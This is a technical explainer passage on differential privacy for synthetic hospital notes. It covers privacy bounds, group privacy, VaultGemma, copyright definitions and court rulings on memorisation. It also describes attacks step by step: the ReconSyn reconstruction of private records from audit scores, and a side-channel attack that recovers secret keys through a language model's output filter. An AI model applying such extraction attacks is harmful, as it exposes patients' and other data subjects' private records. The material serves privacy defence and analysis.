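| 4 | 98.3% | 5.5% | 0.98 |

Random guessing would give a true-positive rate of 5 percent in the second column, so at ε = 0.5 an attacker can do only slightly better than chance. At ε = 4, an attack could in principle flag nearly every member at a 5 percent false-positive rate, but only about one in 18 at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. Real attacks fall well short of these limits. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) caught at most about 18 percent of unusual records at ε = 4 and a false-positive rate of 5 percent.

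At ε = 8 and a 5 percent false-positive rate, the limit on an attacker's true-positive rate is 99.97 percent, which is practically no protection. Yet at the same ε, the chance of copying the tuner's 50-token passage is at most six in a million. This is because multiplying by 2,981 leaves a one-in-a-billion chance tiny but takes 5 percent past 100 percent. A loose privacy budget can therefore make long copies very unlikely and still let an attacker work out who was a patient.

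### Why the choice of similarity measure does not matter

S can be any set of releases, so the hospital does not have to choose a similarity measure in advance. S could be the releases that contain a note with a BLEU score above 0.75 against the tuner's note, those in which his sister would recognise him, or those that an attack invented ten years from now would flag. In each case, his note can raise the probability of S to at most e^ε · q + δ. A recognisable paraphrase is more likely to arise by chance than an exact copy, so its q is higher, and so is its limit.

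An overlap threshold has no equivalent property. A release that passes on one measure may fail on another, as with the near-copies that got through the filter of Ippolito and colleagues.

Tests based on summary statistics can also miss copies of unusual records. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, studied three tests that vendors of synthetic tables commonly use. The tests work much like distance to closest record, and they use only the average or the 5th percentile. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a dataset that contained every unusual private record, altered imperceptibly, along with very many copies of one ordinary point. It passed all three tests because the ordinary points dominated the statistics. Differential privacy, by contrast, applies to every record, however unusual.

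Because the limit covers every attacker, it may be much higher than the real risk. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, a later paper by the same two researchers, notes that attacks come close to the limit only under extreme conditions, such as full access to the model and a training set of two or three records.

Limiting a ratio of probabilities does not by itself prevent copying. An earlier definition, near access-freeness, limits how much likelier a model is to copy a work in response to a single prompt than a model that never saw the work. Cohen proves that a model can meet this definition and still allow word-for-word copying, because a user can recover a few bits of the text with each of many prompts. Under differential privacy, a trained model's privacy budget covers all the prompts anyone will ever send it.

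The guarantee can hold even when the release contains an exact copy of a private passage, since the generator might have written it by chance. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* calls this plausible deniability and gives the example of a UN agency's synthetic data on human trafficking, where being linked to the original records could have severe consequences. If δ is zero and ε is 1, a reader who thought it 50 percent likely that the record was in the data can be at most 73 percent confident after seeing the copy. If δ is positive, the copy may be one of the rare outcomes that the ε bound does not cover, and then the guarantee provides no plausible deniability. In either case, a patient who finds a paragraph of his own notes in the release is unlikely to be reassured.

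### How deleting the matches breaks the guarantee

If a hospital generates notes with differential privacy and then deletes any that match a private note, to protect against copying as well, the differential privacy guarantee no longer holds.

A generator that never reads the private notes, such as a public model that writes 50,000 discharge notes from general instructions, has ε = 0 and δ = 0 because the private data cannot affect it. Suppose its releases contain the sentence "Cataract removed from left eye without complication; home the same day" 20 times on average. The hospital has no eye department, and only one of its 100,000 notes contains this sentence. Let D be the full set of notes and D′ the same set without that patient's. The hospital now deletes every synthetic note that shares a ten-word run with a private one.

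With D, the sentence never appears in the release, while with D′ it appears about 20 times and the chance that it does not appear at all is about two in a billion. Anyone can run the public model to learn how often it writes the sentence. A reader who finds the sentence in the release knows that the patient's note was not in the data, and one who doesn't find it can be almost certain that the note was there.

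Let S be the outcome that the sentence appears. Its probability is almost exactly 1 with D′ and 0 with D, so the inequality requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ. Whatever the value of ε, this holds only if δ is almost 1, which would be no guarantee. Replacing the deleted notes with new ones does not help, because the sentence still never appears.

The gap is harder to notice for a rarer sentence. If the generator wrote the sentence once every two releases on average, its absence from one release would raise an undecided reader's confidence from 50 to 62 percent. After ten filtered releases without it, that confidence would reach 99 percent.

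Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated the effect with points on a plane. They drew 100,000 synthetic datasets from the distribution that had produced the private points, without giving any model access to those points. They then applied a similarity filter that deletes synthetic records too close to private ones. In a plot of the remaining records, every outlying private point sat in a visible hole, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese". Points in the crowded centre were harder to make out, so the filter most clearly exposed the unusual records, which it might have been expected to protect. They add that this simple version of the attack does not scale to data with many columns unless the attacker targets specific records.

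Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, used the same weakness to extract text. They gave a language model a filter that stopped it from writing any 20-token sequence on a stored list, and added 1,000 secret cryptographic keys to the list. The model had never been trained on the keys, so the filter was the only source of information about them. To test a guess about the next token of a key, they repeated the guessed sequence many times in the prompt, so that any capable model would continue the pattern. If the model did not, the filter had probably blocked it because the guess was right. They recovered about 90 percent of the keys, with an average of roughly 340,000 queries.

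Nobody could do this to a hospital that publishes a fixed set of notes and allows no queries. But the differential privacy guarantee still no longer holds, so the hospital would have to argue case by case that no reader could spot a gap.

The filter may not provide much protection. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes such filters as strong protection against several attacks, but unsuitable where a differential privacy guarantee is wanted. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) tested a filter for tables at a range of settings. Stricter settings moved the synthetic records farther from the private ones in every run, but an attack that inferred people's hidden attributes worked about as well as before.

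### Rebuilding private records from audit scores

Ganev and De Cristofaro's main attacks use the scores an audit reports and don't involve a filter. They assume the attacker is a vendor's customer who can generate data from one trained model, add or remove records, submit the result to the tests and see the scores.

An attacker can find out whether a known person was in the private data by submitting a synthetic dataset twice, once with that person's record added. One of the tests measures the share of synthetic records that exactly match a private one. If the share rises, the person was in the data. The attack takes two queries and less than a second, and it was right every time. Conventional membership attacks on the same models mostly scored an AUC below 0.66 and could take more than 120 hours.

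A second attack, ReconSyn, rebuilds records that the attacker does not know:

1. The attacker generates a large sample and looks for small, isolated clusters, where the unusual records are likely to be.
2. The attacker submits candidates from these clusters to the tests, padded with many copies of a common record whose distance is already known. The padding allows the attacker to work out each candidate's distance to its nearest private record from the overall score. A distance of zero means an exact match.
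3. The attacker takes the near misses and changes one column at a time, keeping the changes that reduce the distance, until it reaches zero.

Ganev and De Cristofaro ran ReconSyn against five generators on data that included census records and images of handwritten digits. The attack recovered between 78 and 100 percent of the unusual private records.

Training the generator with differential privacy did not stop the attack. On a reduced census dataset, the attack recovered more than 95 percent of its targets from generators trained at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1. Even when the generator filled each column with random values, the attack recovered about 79 percent of the private records. The leak came from the tests, not the generators, because the tests computed exact answers from the private data and each answer revealed a little more of it.

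The hospital faces less danger than these results suggest, because it would publish one release and allow no queries. When Ganev and De Cristofaro limited the first stage of the attack to one dataset and one set of scores, it recovered 8 to 17 percent of the unusual records in the reduced census data, and most of its guesses were wrong. It recovered none in the other datasets. The attacks were also designed for tables, where a record has a fixed number of columns to correct one by one. The attacks still show that a small ε on the generator does not cover an audit score published next to it. Ganev and De Cristofaro told two leading companies about the attacks before publication. One stopped offering filters together with differentially private training, and the other added differentially private training to its product.

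### Checks that keep the guarantee

The hospital can safely edit or delete synthetic notes if it uses only the release and public information. It can remove notes that contain anything formatted like a telephone number, repeat each other, or copy public web pages. It can ask a doctor to reject implausible notes, though preferably one who never treated these patients, since a doctor's memory of them is also private data. It can also search for canaries, because the testers invented those strings and can look for them without using any patient's note.

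Cleaning the private notes before generation preserves the privacy guarantee if the program treats each note separately, for example by removing names or cutting every note to 1,000 words. Removing near-duplicates can weaken the guarantee, because one patient's note can determine whether others stay in. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited this with an image classifier. They added 256 near-copies of one target image to the training data, so that the target's presence decided whether the cleaning step removed the copies. They then trained with differential privacy at a stated ε of 1, 1.5 and 3, and their attack showed that the true ε for the whole process was at least 7.5, 17 and 22.

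The hospital can and should still run the full overlap audit in private. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* warns that even well-reviewed differential privacy software can contain bugs that silently weaken the protection, and Ponomareva and colleagues consider empirical testing a crucial step before anyone uses or shares the data. The audit should find a long passage unique to one patient only a few times in a million. If a passage appears to be unique, it is much more likely that the software has a bug or that the passage occurs in several notes. The hospital should withhold the release and look for the cause instead of deleting the matching note.

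The decision to withhold a release because of the audit also depends on the private data. If the audit would stop a sound release with probability η, the rule adds at most (1 + e^ε) · η to δ. At ε = 1 and η of one in a million, that is 3.7 in a million, which more than doubles the hospital's δ. The rule should therefore stop a release only for copying that a sound generator would almost never produce. An audit that stops the release whenever it finds a stock sentence would add far more to δ.

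Publishing the audit result uses some of the privacy budget. The hospital could count the private notes that share a ten-word run with the release and add the same noise as it did to the sepsis figure, since one patient also changes this count by at most 1. Counting the matching synthetic notes would work less well, because one patient's note might match thousands of them. Ganev and De Cristofaro object that noisy scores use more budget with every new dataset, which rules them out for companies that promise unlimited data, but a hospital that publishes one release uses that budget only once.

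A control corpus needs protection too, because the following year's notes belong to real patients and the guarantee for the original 100,000 does not cover them. If the hospital deleted synthetic notes that resembled the controls, the gaps would reveal information about those patients in the same way.

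## Copying that the guarantee does not cover

The limits worked out so far assume that a passage occurs in one private note and that the generator has had no other exposure to it. A hospital cannot be sure of either, because doctors paste text from one note into another and a public language model has already been trained on a large part of the web. A release can also copy an author's wording without harming anyone's privacy, and copyright law has its own rules for that.

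### Passages that occur in several notes

Suppose a bus carrying a choir crashes. A doctor writes a 50-token account of the accident and pastes it into the notes of ten injured singers. The account mentions that the driver, a diabetic, passed out at the wheel. Differential privacy limits the effect of each note, but if the hospital removed one, the generator could still learn the account from the other nine.

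The limit for all ten comes from applying the inequality ten times, removing one note at each step. Let p₀ be the chance that the release contains the account when all ten notes are in the data, p₁ the chance with nine of them, and so on. Then p₀ ≤ e^ε · p₁ + δ, and p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₂ + δ. Putting the second into the first gives p₀ ≤ e^(2ε) · p₂ + (1 + e^ε) · δ. For k notes, with q again the chance when none of them is in the data,

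p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · q + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ

This rule is called group privacy. At ε = 1, the ten notes together have an ε of 10, and δ grows by a factor of nearly 13,000, from 3.2 in a million to about 0.04. The chance of copying the account could therefore be as high as 4 percent. If 14 notes contained it, the formula would give a δ above 1, which would not limit the chance of copying.

Nearly all of the 4 percent comes from δ, so the hospital can easily reduce it. Setting δ to 10^-8 lowers the limit for ten notes to 0.015 percent.

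A hospital can also get a tighter limit by calculating the risk for its own procedure, because the general formula has to hold for every procedure with the same ε and δ. Suppose the procedure adds Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise once, with just enough noise to give ε = 1 at the hospital's δ. Ten notes can shift the result ten times as far as one, and the chance that the noise hides a shift of that size can be calculated exactly. The table compares the direct and general limits for the 50-token account, with q at one in a billion.

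| Notes that contain the passage | Group ε | Group δ | Limit from the general formula | Limit for known Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.2 in a million | 3.2 in a million | 0.005 in a million |
| 3 | 3 | 35 in a million | 35 in a million | 0.08 in a million |
| 5 | 5 | 0.027% | 0.027% | 1 in a million |
| 10 | 10 | 4.1% | 4.1% | 0.024% |
| 14 | 14 | Above 1 | None | 0.65% |

Training a model takes thousands of noisy steps on random batches, which need a separate calculation. But even the exact limit loosens quickly, rising more than 200-fold from five notes to ten.

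The simplest remedy is to keep the paragraph in only one of the ten notes, so that the limit for a single note applies again. But removing near-duplicates can itself weaken the guarantee, as with the image classifier that Debenedetti and colleagues attacked. Cutting the section on how an injury happened from every note is safer but loses more text. If the hospital knew which notes belonged together, it could also make each group of linked notes the privacy unit.

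### Secrets that several people know

Removing duplicates works only if the repeated text is worded similarly. The ten singers might each have described the crash to different doctors, in notes that share no long run of words, and all ten notes would still reveal the driver's illness. The driver may have gone to another hospital and have no note in the data, so no choice of which patients to leave out would protect him.

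Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, consider this the main weakness of differential privacy for text. In one example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob discusses it with Charlie. A guarantee that covers everything Alice wrote does not cover Bob's messages. Even if the unit included every conversation Alice took part in, it would not include the one between Bob and Charlie. In another example, from a collection of emails at the energy company Enron, an employee sent a colleague the social security number of his wife, who had written none of the emails.

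Information that many people share can still need strong protection, but group privacy assumes that the need decreases as more people share it. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked files on offshore companies that more than 300 journalists investigated in secret for over a year. If someone had trained a model on the journalists' emails, a guarantee per journalist would have done little to hide the investigation. Deduplication might not have helped either, because the emails were about the same subject without being copies of each other.

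*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) protects secrets instead of whole records, and defines a secret as a run of tokens inside a record. Training is confidential if an attacker who sees the model can hardly tell whether the developer trained it on the secret or on a blank in its place. The definition extends to a set of secrets, so it can cover one password that appears in many records. However, somebody has to mark the secrets first. That is feasible for passwords and telephone numbers, but someone marking the singers' notes would have to recognise that "the chap driving us had one of his sugar turns" is a diagnosis. Brown and colleagues point out that differential privacy is attractive because nobody has to make such judgements.

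Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public. That goes further than their examples require, at least for a hospital. Most of the information about a patient in a discharge note appears only in that note, and the guarantee fully covers it. Brown and colleagues accept that a user is better off when a model is trained with differential privacy than without it. The exceptions at a hospital are relatives who appear in each other's notes, mothers and newborns, outbreaks, and accidents with several victims, and the hospital can look for these cases before it generates anything.

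### Text the generator met in pretraining

The hospital's privacy budget covers only its 100,000 notes. If the hospital fine-tunes a public model, its guarantee does not protect the trillions of tokens the model was already trained on, usually without differential privacy.

Suppose a local newspaper reported the organ tuner's fall and the public model memorised the article. The inequality compares releases made with and without his note, but the generator can reproduce the article in either case. If a release made without his note has a 20 percent chance of repeating a sentence from the article, then at ε = 1 the chance with his note can be as high as 54 percent. The hospital could therefore satisfy differential privacy and still publish a release in which his neighbours could read about him.

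Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling such a model private. People post information online for a particular purpose, such as a telephone number beside a research paper, and others post things about them by mistake or out of malice. People therefore don't always regard text about them as public, even when anyone can read it. If a model trained this way leaks someone's details, that person may ask why a "private" model did so. The developer could honestly answer only that it had not counted those details among the data to protect. Tramèr and colleagues fear that such cases would damage the reputation of differential privacy, even for uses like the census, where it works as people expect.

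They also warn that the hospital might have to send its notes to an outside company, because the best public models are too large for most organisations to run. Differential privacy limits what readers can learn from the release, but not what the company sees during processing.

The gap also affects research results. Sun and colleagues warn that the stated privacy budget does not cover anything the generator saw in pretraining. They found that quality scores tended to be higher when a test dataset overlapped more with the pretraining text.

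Tramèr and colleagues suggest that developers pretrain on curated sources, such as Wikipedia, or on text whose owners have consented to its use. Whether models trained this way would be good enough is an open question. The alternative is to apply differential privacy to the pretraining itself. A hospital can also search the finished release for text from public web pages without using any privacy budget.

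### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) also reports a test of the finished model for memorised text, so the same model has both a formal guarantee and a copying test.

They used the training data for an earlier Google model, Gemma 2, which is about 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles. They trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on every update and adds random noise. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. They packed short documents together and split long ones, so a sequence can hold several people's posts or only part of one post. The guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10.

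A unit of this kind does not solve the problem of repeated text. Sinha and colleagues sampled documents from better sources more often, up to seven times in the worst case but fewer than three times for most sources, and they state that repeated sequences count as separate units. By group privacy, a passage that appears in seven sequences has an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10^-5. If the passage would have a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in the output without being in the training data, the guarantee limits its chance to about 0.12 percent, compared with roughly 7 in a billion for a passage in one sequence. The guarantee gives no useful limit for a web page that other sites have copied hundreds of times. A long blog post split over ten sequences has an ε of 20 as a whole.

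VaultGemma's δ is less strict than it looks because it slightly exceeds the usual limit of one divided by the number of training sequences. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, which puts that limit at 0.8 × 10^-10.

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation using about a million samples from its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens of the original. They counted a text as exactly memorised if all 50 tokens matched, and as approximately memorised if the continuation was within an edit distance of 10 percent, or five tokens. They found no cases of either kind. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had a detectable rate of memorisation, including Gemma 2, which has the same training data and older recipe as VaultGemma.

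The comparison with Gemma 2 makes this good evidence that the noise prevented memorisation. The evidence is also relevant to repeated documents, where the guarantee is weakest, because the samples came from the training data that contains them. The test could still have missed some memorised text. If the million samples were a random selection, finding nothing would rule out rates above about 3 in a million, or about 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. The test also prompts the model only with the exact opening of a passage and would not detect a paraphrase or a remembered fact.

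The privacy protection lowers VaultGemma's performance. It answered 11.2 percent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy, answered 39.8 percent. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short passage, VaultGemma scored 39.1 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 61.0. Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma to non-private models from about five years earlier. That is roughly fair, because GPT-2, from 2019, scored lower than VaultGemma on TriviaQA (6.0 percent) but higher on HellaSwag (47.9 percent).

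*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared the accuracy of free-form text from VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B using FactScore, the share of statements in a text that a reference source supports. On three sets of topics, VaultGemma averaged 43.2, 39.5 and 22.0 percent, against 51.9, 50.4 and 26.6 percent for Gemma 3 1B. On the science topics, 81 of VaultGemma's responses were at least half correct, compared with 219 of Gemma 3 1B's.

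The hospital could use VaultGemma as its public model and fine-tune it with differential privacy, so that both the web text and the notes would have a guarantee. The model's 1,024-token window is long enough for 300-word notes but too short for the real discharge summaries in Sun and colleagues' benchmark, which average 2,726 tokens. A model that invents more facts will probably write more notes in which the drug does not suit the disease.

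### Limiting copies of protected works

The hospital is unlikely to object on copyright grounds to copies of its own notes, but its generator may also have memorised medical textbooks or a copyrighted memory questionnaire. Copyright is a more direct concern for an organisation that publishes synthetic news or fiction. In the United States, an author who sues for copying must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are substantially similar.

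Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built near access-freeness, the single-prompt limit mentioned earlier, on these two requirements. Their "safe" model is one whose developer trained it without access to a given work C. In the main form of the definition, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x)

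With k = 10, the model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to produce any particular text. The safe model's chance of reproducing a long passage of C is so small that 1,024 times that chance is still tiny.

The inequality looks like differential privacy with k in place of ε, but it applies to what the model writes and not to the model itself. Vyas and colleagues note that a model whose weights encoded the whole training set would violate differential privacy, yet could meet their definition as long as its outputs stayed far enough from the protected works. The definition therefore doesn't protect patients' privacy. A leak of ten bits is far too small to copy a novel, but it is more than the one bit needed to reveal whether someone has HIV.

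They also show how to build such a model without adding noise. The developer splits the data so that each protected work falls in only one half, and trains a model on each half. The combined model gives each text a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities the two models give it. A song in the first half gets almost no probability from the model trained on the second half, so the combined model should almost never write it.

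Cohen found a case where this fails. A hypothetical training method files each work under a description of its ideas and returns the work whenever a prompt matches the description. A user asks for rhyming advice about setting out in life, and one half of the data contains Dr Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*. The model trained on that half gives all of its probability to the book, so the smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other text. Once the developer rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the combined model returns the book every time. The method of combining the models allows this because its k varies with the prompt and becomes enormous for this one. Real training methods don't file works this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice.

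Cohen's own definition, which underlies the bound on copying given earlier, takes its name from clean-room reverse engineering. A company gives its engineers the specifications of a rival's product but no access to the product itself, so any resemblance in their work is independent. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. Differential privacy provides this if at most one training item stems from any protected work.

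Cohen thinks that an expert could check this condition for tens of thousands of items, at considerable expense, but calls it hopeless for pretraining data. So the hospital could meet it for its finetuning notes, but the textbooks in the public model's training data would remain uncovered. Nobody, including the user, can check the other condition, that the user would rarely copy in the clean room. Cohen supports it only by observing that people write original work every day despite everything they have read. As a practical rule, he proposes that the company behind a model should pay for an infringement if the copied work appears too often in the model's training data, which experts could check by searching the data.

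### Whether copyright reduces to privacy

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, argue that definitions of this kind are both too strict and too lenient to match copyright law. They are too strict because anyone can freely use facts, ideas and works whose copyright has expired, and fair use can permit even extensive copying of protected expression. The US Supreme Court, for example, sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew, whose parody took much of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". Requiring a model's output to differ substantially from every training text would rule out a great deal of lawful writing.

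The definitions are also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through other works that copy it. Andy Warhol made 16 portraits of the singer Prince from one photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A generator trained on the portraits but not the photograph could still infringe her copyright in the photograph, even though the definitions would treat that generator as safe.

Cohen agrees with both points but says it is a straw man to claim that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy. A strict definition can still be a sufficient condition, and a developer who meets it has done more than the law requires. The danger lies where the definition is more lenient than the law, and the condition on repeated works is meant to address this. Under that condition, the Warhol portraits could not all be in the data. This answers the objection for a small collection whose sources someone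 has traced. For a model pretrained on the web, which is full of quotations and adaptations, Elkin-Koren and colleagues are right, and no choice of privacy budget fixes the problem.

### Memorised text in court

Courts have disagreed about whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musicians, over the lyrics of nine well-known authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that the chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics verbatim in response to simple queries. Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (2025) reports that the court held that memorisation in the model is itself a reproduction, separate from the one in the chatbot's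 answer. The German exception for text and data mining covers copies made while assembling training data, but not memorisation in the model. According to the law firm CMS, the court gave no weight to the fact that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. It was enough that the model could produce them recognisably. The judgment was not yet final when Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI* appeared.

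An English court reached the opposite result in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. It held that the model's weights do not store the protected works, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* explains.

The Munich court took the same view on 31 July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly, and found infringements in the training, the model, the offering of the model and the outputs. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must also pay damages.

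The Munich reasoning creates a difficulty for both overlap audits and near access-freeness, which permits a model to store protected works as long as its outputs don't closely resemble them. An organisation could find no copied lyrics in its release and still have made an unlawful copy inside its generator, if someone could extract the lyrics with a simple prompt. Keeping the generator private would not make that copy lawful.

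None of these rulings depended on the number of matching words, and US law sets no such number either. Elkin-Koren and colleagues explain that it tolerates insignificant copying and does not protect short phrases as such, but that even a brief quotation, such as the three-word "E.T. Phone Home", may infringe if it takes the heart of a work. Judges decide fair use case by case by weighing four factors, only one of which is the amount copied. The hospital's ten-word rule may be a sensible way to find copied text, but passing it gives no legal protection, and a shared run of 15 words from a standard warning may not infringe at all.

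## Choosing the privacy unit and the budget

A hospital that generates its notes with differential privacy has to choose the privacy unit, ε and δ before it starts. The unit comes first, because nobody can interpret ε and δ without it.

### Passage, note, patient or group

When each patient had only one note, protecting a note also protected the patient. Suppose instead that the 100,000 notes come from 40,000 patients with up to five notes each, and that every note has five paragraphs. The hospital could then choose a paragraph, a note or a patient as the privacy unit. Each guarantee in the table has ε = 1 and the rule-of-thumb δ for its number of units. The last two columns show the resulting protection for a note and for a patient with five notes, calculated using group privacy.

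| Privacy unit | Units | Stated δ | Protection for one note | Protection for a patient with five notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 500,000 | 0.5 in a million | ε = 5, δ = 46 in a million | ε = 25, δ above 1 |
| Note | 100,000 | 3.2 in a million | ε = 1, δ = 3.2 in a million | ε = 5, δ = 0.027% |
| Patient | 40,000 | 8.7 in a million | ε = 1, δ = 8.7 in a million | ε = 1, δ = 8.7 in a million |

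The paragraph guarantee has the smallest δ and gives a patient with five notes no protection. It is also the easiest to achieve, since splitting documents artificially enlarges the dataset and leaves each unit with less influence to hide. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore consider it largely meaningless to compare quality scores from studies that used different text units. They add that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the unit, which suggests that those papers protect single examples. The draft US *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) describes two guarantees with identical ε and δ that cannot be compared because their units differ.

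A unit can also be larger than a person. If several hospitals pooled their notes, each might want to hide all its patients as a group. This is rarely feasible because the best methods need at least tens of thousands of units, and few projects could recruit that many hospitals.

Some organisations' privacy guarantees cover only a limited period of each person's data. According to the blog *Ted is writing things*, Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel, uses ε = 2 per user per week. Adding the weekly budgets gives a total ε of 104 for someone whose data it used every week for a year.

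Protecting patients requires knowing which notes belong to the same patient. If a woman has one hospital number under her maiden name and another under her married name, a guarantee of ε = 1 per number weakens to ε = 2 for her. Ponomareva and colleagues accept small errors like this because the protection weakens gradually, but they want organisations to disclose the errors. They recommend a unit of one person or larger wherever possible.

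### Patients with several notes

Suppose 12,000 of the 40,000 patients have one note, 10,000 have two, 8,000 have three, 6,000 have four and 4,000 have five. The hospital wants a per-patient guarantee of ε = 3 and δ = 8.7 × 10⁻⁶, which it could achieve in three ways.

It could keep one randomly chosen note per patient and discard the other 60,000. Software that protects single notes then protects patients too.

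The hospital could keep all the notes and divide the budget by five, running the same software at ε = 0.6 per note. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest dividing δ by five as well, but this is only approximate. By the group privacy formula, a patient with five notes would then have a δ of 40 in a million, which is above one divided by the number of patients. The hospital has to divide δ by 23 to reach its target.

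The hospital could also keep all the notes and use accounting designed for several records per person. Instead of relying on the general group privacy formula, this accounting calculates how much five notes could change the output of the hospital's own procedure. During training, it can use the fact that a patient's notes seldom enter the same batch, the random group of notes used for one update.

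The table compares these options for the simplest procedure, which sums one number per note and adds Gaussian noise to the total once. The noise is given as a multiple of the largest effect one note can have on the total.

| Method | Notes used | Noise | Noise per 100,000 notes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One note per patient | 40,000 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Up to five notes, budget divided by five | 100,000 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
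| Up to five notes, direct accounting | 100,000 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Up to two notes, direct accounting | 68,000 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

Direct accounting saves little here. Dividing the budget requires 2 percent more noise than direct accounting at ε = 3 and about 8 percent more at ε = 8. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the savings can be significant in training.

The limit on notes per patient matters much more. If the hospital allows five, it must add enough noise to hide a patient with five notes, although only one patient in ten has that many. Keeping one note per patient gives the least noise for the amount of data, but it discards text that may be the only description of a rare condition. It also reduces the share of notes from patients who had five, from a fifth of the collection to a tenth.

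Ponomareva and colleagues think that keeping more than one record per person often helps because the data is more varied. They cite the median number of records per person as a reasonable limit, and for this hospital the median is two.

Training can instead limit the combined effect of all of a patient's notes on each update. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) compared this approach with group privacy and tested different ways of selecting each user's records. Ponomareva and colleagues say that limiting the effect per person often works better for the same amount of computation, especially when people's data differ greatly. But the training software has to track which patient each note belongs to, and none of the well-known libraries offers this yet.

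Some notes concern two people, such as a mother and her newborn, and the hospital can count these towards both patients' limits. A simple procedure goes through the notes in order and accepts each one only if no patient it concerns has reached the limit. One patient's notes can then affect whether another's are kept, and the privacy accounting has to allow for this.

### Setting δ

The hospital should set δ from the number of units, which is now 40,000 patients instead of 100,000 notes. One divided by 40,000 is 25 in a million, and the rule of thumb gives 8.7 in a million.

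Software defaults for δ need checking. NeMo Platform's *Differential Privacy Tutorial*, which documents a commercial tool for generating synthetic data, gives δ as 1/n^1.2 in one place and 1/n² in another. For 40,000 patients, the first is 3 in a million and the second is 0.6 in a billion, nearly 5,000 times smaller. The tutorial also describes values up to one in 10,000 as typical. At that δ, a procedure that publishes each patient's full notes with probability δ would expose four patients on average.

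Lowering δ adds relatively little noise. In the simple procedure above, with one note per patient, lowering δ from 8.7 in a million to 10^-8 raises the noise from 1.4 to 1.8, while lowering ε from 3 to 1 instead raises it to 3.8. The hospital can therefore use a δ far below the rule of thumb, which also gives much better protection against copying of passages that occur in several patients' notes.

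### Choosing ε

The guide by Ponomareva and colleagues, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in July 2026, sorts values of ε into three tiers:

- Up to 1, the formal guarantee is strong, but the synthetic data is often of very low quality.
- Up to 10, the guarantee is reasonable. Most academic work and products use values in this range, and the guide strongly encourages testing the result and removing identifiers from the data beforehand.
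- Above 10, the guarantee means little by itself, and the organisation has to rely on those other measures.

The tiers assume that the unit is a person and that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one person. Some papers instead call datasets neighbouring if they differ by replacing one record with another. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so an ε of 6 under that definition corresponds to roughly 3 under the hospital's.

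The privacy guarantee varies greatly within the middle tier. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a neighbour was a patient. Leaving δ aside, the release can raise that to at most 2.7 percent at ε = 1, 17 percent at ε = 3, 60 percent at ε = 5 and 99.6 percent at ε = 10. Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε = 10 as "formally almost vacuous", but call it reasonable because real attackers know much less than the definition assumes and large models trained at much lower values produce poor text. For values near 10, then, the protection depends mostly on how weak known attacks are. Two training runs with the same ε and δ can also leak different amounts, depending on settings such as the batch size.

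There is no agreed rule for choosing ε, and practice varies. NIST names a lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy well. Google's word-prediction models for its phone keyboard have ε values from 0.69 to 10.61, depending on the language. NeMo Platform's tutorial labels values above 10 as weak, yet recommends starting between 8 and 12 for most uses. The same tutorial includes a function that suggests 1 to 3 for medical data.

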